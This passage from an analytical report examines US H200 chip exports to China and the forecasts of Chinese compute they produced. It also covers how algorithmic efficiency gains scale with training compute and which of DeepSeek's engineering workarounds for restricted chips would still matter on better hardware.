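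The price adjustment makes sense if Chinese companies can buy as many H200s as they like. When Washington or Beijing limits the number of chips, a lower price doesn't let them buy more, and the factor stays at about 4.3. The same objection applies to IFP's finding that Chinese laboratories could match an American training cluster for about 50% more money.

### Do chips for China cost American buyers theirs?

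The gap between the two countries also depends on how the exports affect American supply. In its March 2026 report, IFP argues that every H200 made for China takes more computing power from American customers than China gains. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200 needs eight of the same type, so making 100,000 H200s uses the memory for 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, American customers lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains (0.75 × 2.3).

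The calculation assumes that memory suppliers can't produce more, and IFP calls its results the maximum trade-off. There is good evidence that supply was tight in 2026. All three large memory makers had sold out for the year, and new factories at SK Hynix and Micron were not due to reach mass production until at least 2027. When Beijing delayed approval of H200 imports in early 2026, Nvidia reportedly moved manufacturing capacity from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which suggests that the two compete for capacity. Over several years, though, Chinese orders could help pay for new factories, which would reduce the loss.

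IFP also assumes that American customers would have bought all the displaced chips. About a quarter of the world's AI compute goes to other countries. If a quarter of the displaced B200s would also have gone to those countries, the American loss would be about 1.3 times China's gain.

Exporting chips that Nvidia has already made uses no new memory. The company reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. IFP found only weak public evidence that American buyers wanted them at the price offered to China. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

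Even at its maximum, the displacement is small compared with American supply. If Nvidia had to make all 890,000 chips under the cap from scratch, the loss would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 7% of what Epoch AI expects the company to produce in 2026. This would narrow the gap slightly without making China's own jump any larger.

### The forecasts against deliveries

By November 2026 Beijing had let in perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 H200s, so the forecasts based on the cap were too high by a factor of 15 to 30. Most of them described what the rule permitted and did not predict that China would buy that much. CNAS noted in January that Chinese customs officials were reportedly telling agents that H200s could not enter. IFP was further off, because in December 2025 it observed that Beijing had imposed no restrictions on the H200, and it expected Chinese companies to buy large quantities.

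The same forecasts were far too low for domestic chips. If China had bought everything under the cap and made the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expected, it would have gained 1.28 million H200-equivalents in 2026. It is on course for 1.15 million, with 1.1 million from its own factories and about 45,000 imported H200s, not counting smuggled chips. The independent forecast also had too many H200s and too few Huawei chips, but these errors offset each other, so its total was about right.

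IFP's estimate for the case without exports has also held up, although both of its inputs were too low. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Nvidia accounts for 63% of American output, as IFP assumes, and the United States keeps three-quarters of the total, American customers get about 27 million, roughly 25 times China's 1.1 million.

However, a domestic H100-equivalent delivers less computing power in practice than an imported one. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's 910C reached about 80% of the speed its specifications imply. If that holds for all Chinese chips, the 1.1 million domestic H100-equivalents count as about 880,000, and the imported H200s bring China's gain in 2026 to about 925,000. The gain would have been nearly twice as large with the full quota of 890,000 H200s.

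## Whether efficiency gains carry over to larger training runs

Extra chips multiply a laboratory's effective compute by the same factor as its training compute only if its methods save the same proportion of compute in larger runs. The capability jump will be smaller than the increase in training compute implies if the methods save proportionally less in those runs, and larger if they save more.

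### Efficiency as a function of compute

Researchers usually quote a method's compute-equivalent gain as a single number, such as a factor of 23 for the transformer in translation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain for a run of that size. A single published number is the value of f for one size of run.

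A method with a constant gain of 2 halves the compute required for every run. A rising gain might be 2 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 8 in a run of 10²⁶. A falling gain might start at 2 and drop to 1 as runs get larger, at which point the new method saves no compute.

To use this in a forecast, suppose that algorithmic efficiency (A) varies as a power of the compute in the run, so that A = aCᵇ for some constant a. The exponent b is zero for a constant gain, positive for a rising one and negative for a falling one. Effective compute is then

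E = C × A = aC¹⁺ᵇ

and multiplying C by k multiplies E by k¹⁺ᵇ. If a laboratory's largest run grows by a factor of 3.5, its effective compute grows by a factor of about 4.0 when b is 0.1 and about 3.1 when b is −0.1.

The toy example of the two countries shows how this affects a capability jump. After three years, the leading state had 64 units of compute and an efficiency of 27, while the restricted state had one unit until an inflow gave it 16. Suppose both states know the same methods, and that 27 is their efficiency in a run of the leader's size.

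| b | Restricted state's E before the inflow | After the inflow | Size of the jump | Leader's advantage, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 41 | 496 | 12 times | 42, then 3.5 |
| 0 | 27 | 432 | 16 times | 64, then 4 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 376 | 21 times | 97, then 4.6 |

If efficiency gains increase with the size of the training run, a restricted state's capability jumps more when it regains access to advanced chips, mainly because it was weaker beforehand. Despite the larger jump, it ends up lower than it would with constant gains (376 rather than 432), because its training runs are still only a quarter the size of the leader's.

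### Where past gains came from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that figure from the gains due to individual improvements. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards. In each ablation, they replaced one modern component with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, which is its error in predicting the next piece of text.

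| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the size of each adjustment | | Under 1.05 |

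The gains were even smaller in combination. Multiplying the separate results for four changes made since the first transformers predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but a model with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute as a modern one. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs gave 2.7. The researchers suggest that old components work better with each other than in a modern model. Multiplying the gains reported in a laboratory's papers will therefore tend to overestimate its efficiency.

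Altogether, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of model that transformers replaced. Published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces and a design called mixture of experts raise the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million to see whether the transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimate of the unavoidable loss, 1.9, and measured how fast the rest fell as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get the remainder down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5.

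The exponents of the fitted curves give a value for b. The transformer's avoidable loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.093, and the LSTM's to compute to the power −0.067. Dividing the first exponent by the second gives 1 + b = 1.39. Multiplying a transformer's compute by 10 therefore cuts its avoidable loss by the same factor as multiplying an LSTM's compute by about 24.

The smaller changes since 2017 hardly altered the exponent, which was 0.089 for a transformer with the four older components. This implies a b of about 0.04. Gundlach and colleagues treat these gains as constant, and for a 3.5-fold inflow the difference would be only about 6%. Switching from stochastic gradient descent to AdamW also barely changed the exponent.

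The other change that depended on scale was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers put most of any increase into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase both equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the newer rule:

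| Compute under the older rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ operations | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The gain falls, disappears and then rises, so no single value of b describes it.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate efficiency gains at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute of a notable model in 2023. They attribute a 352-fold gain to replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7-fold to Chinchilla scaling and about 2.6-fold to everything else, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers divide the credit using logarithms, which gives 88% of it to the first two changes, both of which depended on scale.

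The total is very uncertain because it depends on extending the curves so far. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each piece of text, the largest transformer run in the experiment took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 is for a run about 65,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total would fall from 3,360 to 485 or rise to 35,860. Other researchers, using other data and settings, have measured exponents for transformers between 0.092 and 0.154, a range wider than the whole difference between transformers and LSTMs here. Both designs in this experiment learned from the same text, which makes the comparison fairer. But developers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and few have tried with LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs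 might shrink the difference.

The 88% is more reliable than the total, since the two changes account for most of the gain under every variation the researchers tried. But it is a share of only the gains they could reconstruct, and it excludes improvements in data. The 22,000 may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite a paper by Whitfill arguing that a statistical bias inflated it by about a factor of ten. If so, their 3,360 would more than account for the corrected figure of about 2,200.

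### Which gains count towards a jump in China

The formula's value for China should not be 0.39, because that number compares transformers with LSTMs. When the export controls began in October 2022, leading Chinese laboratories were already using transformers, and Hoffmann and colleagues had already published Chinchilla scaling. Any jump would depend on how methods developed since then perform in larger runs.

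Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a series of mixture-of-experts models of increasing size. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. The same models show no growth against ordinary transformers, because the researchers assume a constant gain of 2 for mixture of experts. A high measured rate of algorithmic progress may therefore reflect an old method falling further behind in larger runs rather than new inventions.

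This also weakens the overhang argument's assumption that a state with no new chips would keep tripling its efficiency every year. That rate comes from models whose training compute was growing fast. For small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate only about a 20-fold gain over ten years, or 35% a year, and much of that came from the transformer. Chinese laboratories train far larger models and have kept adding chips, so their rate should be higher than 35%. It is probably still lower than it would be if their runs had grown as fast as American ones, and they would gain some of the missing efficiency once they regained access to advanced chips.

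### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts is the most important recent method whose efficiency gains have been found to depend on scale. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. This lets them store a great deal while doing little arithmetic for each word. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every piece of text. DeepSeek's models use mixture of experts.

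For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, to measure how much compute the design saves. They varied the number and size of the experts and compared runs of about 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. In every design they tested, the advantage over dense models grew with compute. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, they predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² operations. Their fitted coefficients imply a b of about 0.1 for this design.

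They then tested the prediction with two larger models, each trained on a trillion tokens. One was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The other was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, but it used only 0.85 billion for each token, so it needed about a seventh of the compute. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the mixture-of-experts model scored slightly higher on average across a range of tests, at 45.5 against 44.0. Despite the nearly equal losses, it did much worse on one set of hard reasoning tasks, at 35.7 against 48.0.

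This is good evidence for a gain of about 7 near 10²² operations, but weaker evidence for gains in much larger runs. If b stayed at 0.1, the gain would reach about 18 at 10²⁶, but no run in the study was close to that size. The gain also measures only savings in arithmetic. Experts take up memory even when idle, and sending data between experts on different chips takes time, so a real cluster would save less.

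*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from more than 280 experiments. The saving grew with the size of the run and the number of experts, provided that developers also adjusted the model's size and the amount of training text. Clark and colleagues (2022) found the opposite because they trained all their models on the same amount of text. Mixture-of-experts models do best with fewer active parameters and more text, so the larger ones in that study probably had too little text to learn from, as Tian and colleagues point out.

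Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that, with 10²² training operations, the best dense model learns from 89 billion tokens of text and the best model with 32 experts learns from 137 billion. A laboratory that received more chips but no more good text could therefore lose some of the growing efficiency gain from using experts. This could matter for China, since DeepSeek's founder has named data as one of the country's weaknesses.

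Memory also limits the gains from mixture of experts. If the finished model must fit on a single H100, Ludziejewski and colleagues recommend 16 experts for a training budget of 10²² operations, 8 for 10²³ and an ordinary dense model for 10²⁴. With the memory of eight H100s, 16 experts are still best at 10²⁴. So a laboratory needs enough memory to run the finished models to benefit fully from the method in larger training runs.

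*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) gives a more cautious mathematical analysis, deriving an upper limit on the error of a mixture-of-experts model. The limit has three parts, which account for too few active parameters, too little data and the difficulty of choosing among experts. When a developer divides compute optimally, the limit falls at the same rate as for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. The total number of experts affects the limit only logarithmically. On this analysis, the experts change performance mostly by a constant factor, which would make b roughly zero.

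The two results are compatible because the theory covers the worst case. It guarantees that the error falls at least as fast as the limit, and real models can do better if their experts learn to specialise. Zoubeirou a Mayaki's own small experiments show this. Increasing the pool from 16 to 64 experts, with four active at a time, reduced the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, although the theory predicts a slightly higher loss. Tian's group measured the advantage directly in much larger runs, so 0.1 is a better estimate than zero within the range it tested. The theory is still a reason not to assume that the gain keeps rising forever.

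Estimates of the gain's size range from 2 to 20. Gundlach and colleagues use 2, based on older studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from a research organisation, cites a study that found a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ operations. Tian and colleagues think that study's figures are higher partly because it used the same training settings for every model and activated a smaller share of the experts. For an inflow of chips, the gain's size matters less than how fast it grows with compute, because a laboratory that uses mixture of experts already has the gain, whether it is 2, 7 or 20. A b of 0.1 would add only 13% to the effect of a 3.5-fold increase in compute.

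### Gains that shrink

Sanderson and colleagues tested individual methods more directly by training small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, using a public program called nanoGPT. They expected layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, which rearranges a calculation so that the chip moves less data, to help equally at both sizes. They expected multi-query attention, which shares some stored data to save memory, and sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the earlier ones, to help more in the larger model.

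| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

As expected, the last two methods wasted compute in the small model and neither saved nor wasted much in the larger one. But the combined gain from the methods whose benefit was supposed to stay constant fell by almost half.

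Taken literally, that fall implies a b of about −0.8, and the three methods would become useless at about 220 million parameters. Developers routinely use them in much larger models, so the fall is more likely to come from the design of the experiment. The researchers stopped every run after 50,000 steps because of the cost, but a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000. They may therefore have measured how quickly each method starts to help rather than how much it saves over a full run. They also tested only two model sizes, which differ by a factor of about two, and that is too few to establish a trend.

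The sparse-attention figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, clearly better than the baseline's 3.542. By the researchers' definition, the gain should therefore be above 1, but they report 0.96. If the losses are right, sparse attention improved even more with size than the table suggests.

Counting operations can miss useful efficiency gains. FlashAttention barely changed the number of operations, but it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the small model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. It raised utilisation, and more for the larger model. In the formula for effective compute, this gain counts towards C rather than A.

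Better evidence for falling gains may come from data filtering. Many developers remove pages that look poor from their training text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper that Forethought cites, claims that filtering helps when compute is scarce but helps less as compute grows, until not filtering at all is best. This makes sense if the best pages are enough to train a small model but not a large one. A restricted laboratory that had put great effort into choosing its text might then lose part of its advantage in a larger run.

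### Reinforcement learning

All these measurements concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a trained model attempts problems with checkable answers and developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the resulting "reasoning" models improved on their predecessors as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though they cost considerably more to run.

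Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably rise with scale, but says no study has yet cleanly measured how they vary with compute. One reason they might rise is that a model must sometimes succeed for training to have anything to reinforce. Suppose a model tries each problem 100 times. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it will fail every attempt on about 99% of the problems and have almost nothing to learn from, whereas a larger model that succeeds once in 50 attempts will average about two successes per problem. Forethought also points to studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones.

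A chip inflow could therefore have a larger effect than one would estimate from the pretraining figures, if it lets a laboratory build a base model good enough for reinforcement learning to work on harder problems. The effect would be strongest for laboratories whose base models are just short of good enough. DeepSeek and its main Chinese competitors already train reasoning models, so their base models are already good enough for many tasks.

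This is hard to measure properly because reinforcement learning comes after many other choices about data and training, any of which could change the result. Forethought argues that reinforcement learning is probably most valuable for helping models with unfamiliar problems, and knows of no agreed public test for that. For now, nobody can responsibly estimate b for reinforcement learning.

### Finding large-scale methods on small clusters

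A method can contribute to a jump only if somebody in the restricted state knows about it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied how much computing power it takes to invent new methods. He listed 36 innovations used in pretraining Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

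About half of the 36 innovations Barnett studied would still have been possible if a government had limited researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computing operations, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a model. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many processors, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

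His estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later work needed to show that a method still works in large models. They also exclude anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. He counts every innovation equally, so "half the innovations" could account for much more or much less than half of the efficiency gains.

Among innovations that took substantial computation to develop, the number of operations needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 a typical innovation will need about 10²⁴ operations and a cluster of around 1,000 H100s. That would exclude most universities, but a Chinese internet company with 10,000 H200s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

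Gundlach and colleagues are more pessimistic about what a laboratory can discover on a small cluster. A method whose gain rises with scale may look modest or even harmful in a small test, so researchers may drop it. Suppose that b is 0.1 and that, at 10²⁰ operations, one method saves 10% of the compute (a gain of 1.1) and another wastes a fifth of it (a gain of 0.8). A busy laboratory might well reject both, although at 10²⁶ operations their gains would be 4.4 and 3.2.

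The most important example, however, supports Barnett. All the published experiments in "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, ran on a single machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. Even at that size, the transformer clearly beat the older systems. A method that improves greatly with scale can still be easy to find if it already works well at small scale. A restricted laboratory is likely to miss the methods whose efficiency gain starts near or below 1, like sparse attention in Sanderson's smaller model.

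Laboratories can also test a method at several sizes to see whether its gain grows, instead of judging it by one result. Ant Group's researchers did this in a restricted state, using runs of at most about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to predict a gain at 10²². Even 300 runs at the top of that range would take 10,000 H200s about six hours. For the largest Chinese companies, then, the gap between the largest test they can run and the runs they hope to do later is a bigger obstacle than the computing needed to test several sizes.

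Kaplan's rule shows how results from small training runs can mislead at larger scales. Later researchers traced its errors partly to the small size of the original experiments. The rule was almost exactly right for runs near 10¹⁹ operations, so a laboratory limited to that size could have followed it for years without noticing a problem. Following it at 10²⁴ operations would have wasted about 94% of the compute.

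A shortage of chips probably also affects which methods researchers work on. Barnett expects researchers with few chips to favour innovations that take little compute to develop and that suit smaller systems. If they keep whatever works best at their own scale, they will tend to end up with methods whose gains stay constant or shrink as scale increases. They can partly correct for this by reading other people's papers, but the developers with the largest clusters now publish little about how they train their best models.

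Such a laboratory can apply its existing methods as soon as chips arrive. For pretraining, a reasonable working range for b is −0.1 to 0.1, so a 3.5-fold increase in compute would multiply effective compute by 3.1 to 4.0. The difference from 3.5 is small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips will arrive and who will get them.

The laboratory can also start testing ideas, including ones it once rejected, at sizes it could not reach before. Forethought argues that this makes good methods easier to recognise, because a gain that was hard to distinguish from noise in a small run becomes obvious in a large one. These discoveries could eventually be worth more than the correction above. But they aren't part of the overhang, since the laboratory still has to make them, and each one takes time and chips that could have gone into the next model.

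## Which methods built for restricted chips still help on better ones

How much a method helps can depend on the chip as well as the size of the run. Engineers who can't buy the best chips spend much of their effort getting around the weaknesses of the ones they have, and some of that work loses its value when they get better chips.

Whether a method still helps on better chips depends on whether the resource it saves is still scarce there. A training run can be short of arithmetic operations, memory, or bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data. Operations will always be scarce, because a laboratory that saves some can use them to train a bigger model. Bandwidth was scarce on the H800 partly because its links were slowed. A method that only makes up for slow links helps less on an H200, which has full-speed links.

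Suppose slow links would limit a laboratory to 25% of its chips' peak speed, and clever scheduling raises that to 39%. If unrestricted chips with the same peak speed reach 42%, this laboratory gains 8% in speed from each chip it replaces, while one that never solved the problem gains 68%. Good workarounds therefore make a later capability jump smaller, because the laboratory already has most of the benefit.

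### DeepSeek-V3, method by method

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s. The company published its training method in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the chip's limits shaped the model.

The largest saving comes from mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of one), because most layers send the token to eight of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. This saving holds on any chip. In V3, though, moving tokens between experts on different chips would have added about as much time as the arithmetic itself if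 DeepSeek had not found a way to do both at once. Experts also take up memory when idle, so the method is more attractive on chips with more memory and faster links.

DeepSeek's compressed attention saves memory. To produce the next token, a model reads numbers that it stored for every earlier one. V3 compresses these to 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama uses 516. A document of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up 9 gigabytes instead of 66, on an H800 that has 80. The H200 has more, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that models' memory needs grow by over 1,000% a year and the capacity of fast memory by less than 50%, so memory should stay scarce. The method does little for pretraining and mainly lets a laboratory serve more users per chip and generate more attempts during reinforcement learning.

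DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can in theory process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. But the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, and in one test with sums of 4,096 products the error reached nearly 2%. To limit this error, DeepSeek's engineers moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. They also gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that one extreme value would not make all the others less precise. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

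The H100 and H200 have the same kind of arithmetic circuits as the H800, so eight-bit training isn't a workaround for export controls, and DeepSeek's recipe should carry over to an H200 almost unchanged. Nvidia's Blackwell chips handle the scaling for small groups of numbers in hardware, so DeepSeek could use the same method there with less of its own code.

The communication scheduling comes closest to a pure workaround. An H800's links to the other chips in its server run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across chips and needs fast links between them. It wrote a schedule called DualPipe that has the chips do arithmetic on one batch of text while exchanging data for another, and it set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processor blocks to handle the traffic. It also changed the model so that V3's router can send a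 token to experts on at most four servers, even if better-suited experts are on a fifth, because the network between servers is slower still.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on V3's successor, gives a formula that helps show how much of this work an H200 would make unnecessary. Sending a token to an expert takes 3h bytes of traffic and leads to 6hd operations, or 2d operations per byte, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d is the width of the expert. In the larger V4 model d is 3,072, so each gigabyte a second of bandwidth supports about 6.1 trillion operations a second. An H200 running at its 8-bit peak of roughly 1,980 trillion operations a second would need about 320 gigabytes a second. Its links inside a server carry 450 in each direction, which is enough, while the H800's carry only 200.

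But DeepSeek's network gave each chip only 50 gigabytes a second between servers, and an H200 on the same network would get no more. Much of the scheduling would therefore still help. It would help far less on Nvidia's GB200 racks, which join 72 Blackwell chips with links of 900 gigabytes a second in each direction. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the time to exchange data for one layer during inference would fall from 121 to 6.7 microseconds on those racks, but Chinese companies can't buy them legally.

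DeepSeek dropped the four-server rule in V4, after redesigning how it divides the work among chips. A laboratory can easily leave such a rule out of its next model, but a finished model keeps the rule unless the laboratory trains it further.

The same test gives mixed results for four of DeepSeek's other methods.

| Method | What it saves | Value on better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting an extra token at each step (V3) | Time in inference, with text generation 1.8 times as fast | Remains |
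| Compressed sparse attention (V4) | 73% of the operations and 90% of the stored numbers per token, compared with V3.2, when the text is a million tokens long | Remains, mainly for long documents |
| 4-bit numbers for the experts (V4) | Memory | Could grow, since future chips could in theory do the arithmetic a third more efficiently |
| Logarithmic number format (tested but not used) | Bandwidth | None until chips can convert the numbers quickly; on current ones conversion adds 50% to 100% overhead |

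DeepSeek developed the last two methods before any hardware could fully exploit them, which makes them a small example of an overhang. The H200 could not fully exploit them either, because it belongs to the same generation as the H800.

### What the comparison with Llama measures

Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, and DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours. V3 performs as well as Llama or better, so Sanderson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain of about 11.

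Nearly all of that gain comes from doing less arithmetic. Llama uses 9.8 times as many operations per token, and both developers report training on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves a factor of only about 1.1 for everything else. With 8-bit arithmetic and all its scheduling, DeepSeek got slightly more work out of each chip-hour than Meta got from unrestricted chips with 16-bit arithmetic. V3's chips ran at 39% of their 16-bit peak, or about 20% of their 8-bit peak, which is still good for a model that has to move so much data. If the 11-fold gain is taken at face value, a factor of roughly ten should remain after a change of chips.

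The comparison with Llama shows what sparsity saves, not how far DeepSeek was ahead of the best American laboratories, because Meta chose to build a dense model. Sanderson and colleagues consider a factor of 7 more reliable for mixture of experts, based on an older experiment that gave dense and mixture-of-experts models the same number of operations. Their method also can't separate the effects of better training text from those of better algorithms.

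DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on reasoning produced by its R1 series of models. The 5,000 chip-hours it reports for this last stage of training don't include those used to create R1. V3's web text may also have contained answers from other companies' chatbots, though it is unclear how many. Learning from a stronger model lets a laboratory catch up with little computing, but it helps less as the laboratory approaches the best model it can learn from. More chips wouldn't multiply the gains from this method.

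The 2.788 million hours also exclude earlier research and trial runs. This distorts the ratio only if DeepSeek experimented more than Meta, relative to the size of its final run. That is possible. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and its parent company had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, and the cluster that trained V3 would be 4% of them.

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had secretly used H100s. CSIS repeats a good argument against this from the analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many of V3's methods suit chips with limited bandwidth. A laboratory with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to put so much work into them.

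### DeepSeek-V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. By the usual approximation, Pro's pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3's, and Flash's took a quarter as many as Pro's.

Accounts differ on how much of this training ran on Huawei's Ascend chips. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used them to train the model. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, relaying Reuters, reports a narrower claim from Huawei, that its chips were used for part of Flash's training. According to Quartz (2026), the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown. DeepSeek's own report describes using both makes of chip to test the code that moves tokens between experts, but its description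 of the pretraining set-up names neither.

Huawei's narrower claim is the safest to rely on, and the later stages of training are the most likely place for its chips. In a livestream that the South China Morning Post covered, Huawei's engineers presented their work on V4 as for inference. TrendForce describes the training code that Huawei supplied as an aid to fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also concerns the stages after pretraining, run on V4 models with a large Ascend system.

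Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, reaches a similar conclusion from the unconfirmed transcript of Liang's investor meeting. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham estimates that these could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its reinforcement learning, which mostly consists of generating and scoring answers on separate copies of the model. Pretraining is harder for Huawei's chips because it requires constant exchange of updates across the whole cluster.

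He estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches three to five Ascend chips for inference and eight to ten for training, although its raw speed is only about five times that of an Ascend. A lab that moved its training from Ascends to Nvidia chips might therefore gain up to twice as much as a count of H100-equivalents suggests.

The strongest claim for pretraining on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a delivery company. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model about the size of V4-Pro, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham finds this technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan has not published the run's duration or utilisation. The model scores below the leading models. Each chip had less memory than an H800, so Meituan's engineers split the work across the cluster in six ways.

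If a laboratory like this gets Nvidia chips, it can keep its data and most of what it has learned about model design, but it has to rewrite or retune its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. A way of splitting a model that suits 50,000 weak chips is also wasteful on a smaller number of strong ones. Number formats may change too. Huawei's 910C can't process the 8-bit format DeepSeek trains in, so DeepSeek has converted its models to 8-bit integers to run them on that chip.

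V4's release gives some idea of how long such work takes. According to SemiAnalysis, one of Nvidia's programs for running models worked poorly with V4, and SemiAnalysis had to repair Nvidia's published code for one of the model's new components. AMD's chips also ran V4 poorly at first, but AMD's engineers greatly improved their performance within a month. Both cases involve inference with a published model, and training code is harder to move because it also has to calculate every adjustment to the model accurately.

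DeepSeek would probably lose little time adapting to better Nvidia chips. It has kept its Nvidia code up to date, and it writes many kernels in TileLang, a programming language that makes them quicker to develop and change. A lab that had abandoned Nvidia's software altogether would have much more to rebuild.

### What can go wrong on a much larger cluster

A training recipe that works on 2,000 chips may fail on 50,000, even if the chips are familiar. DeepSeek tests each new technique on small models, makes minor adjustments at large scale and then commits to a single full run. This worked well for V3, which DeepSeek trained without having to roll back to an earlier saved version.

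Some settings have to change with the size of the model. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A rate that is too high can make training unstable, and one that is too low wastes compute. DeepSeek set the peak rate for the larger V4-Pro about a quarter lower than for V4-Flash and raised the maximum amount of text per step from 75.5 to 94.4 million tokens. A laboratory that makes a much bigger jump in model size has to extrapolate these settings further, and it can make only a few full-size attempts.

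The router also has to spread work evenly across the experts. If it sends too much to a few of them, the chips that hold those experts fall behind and the rest of the cluster waits. DeepSeek adds a small correction to each expert's score, which is lowered after a step in which the expert got too much work and raised after one in which it got too little. This kept the load balanced throughout V3's training, and DeepSeek used the method again for V4.

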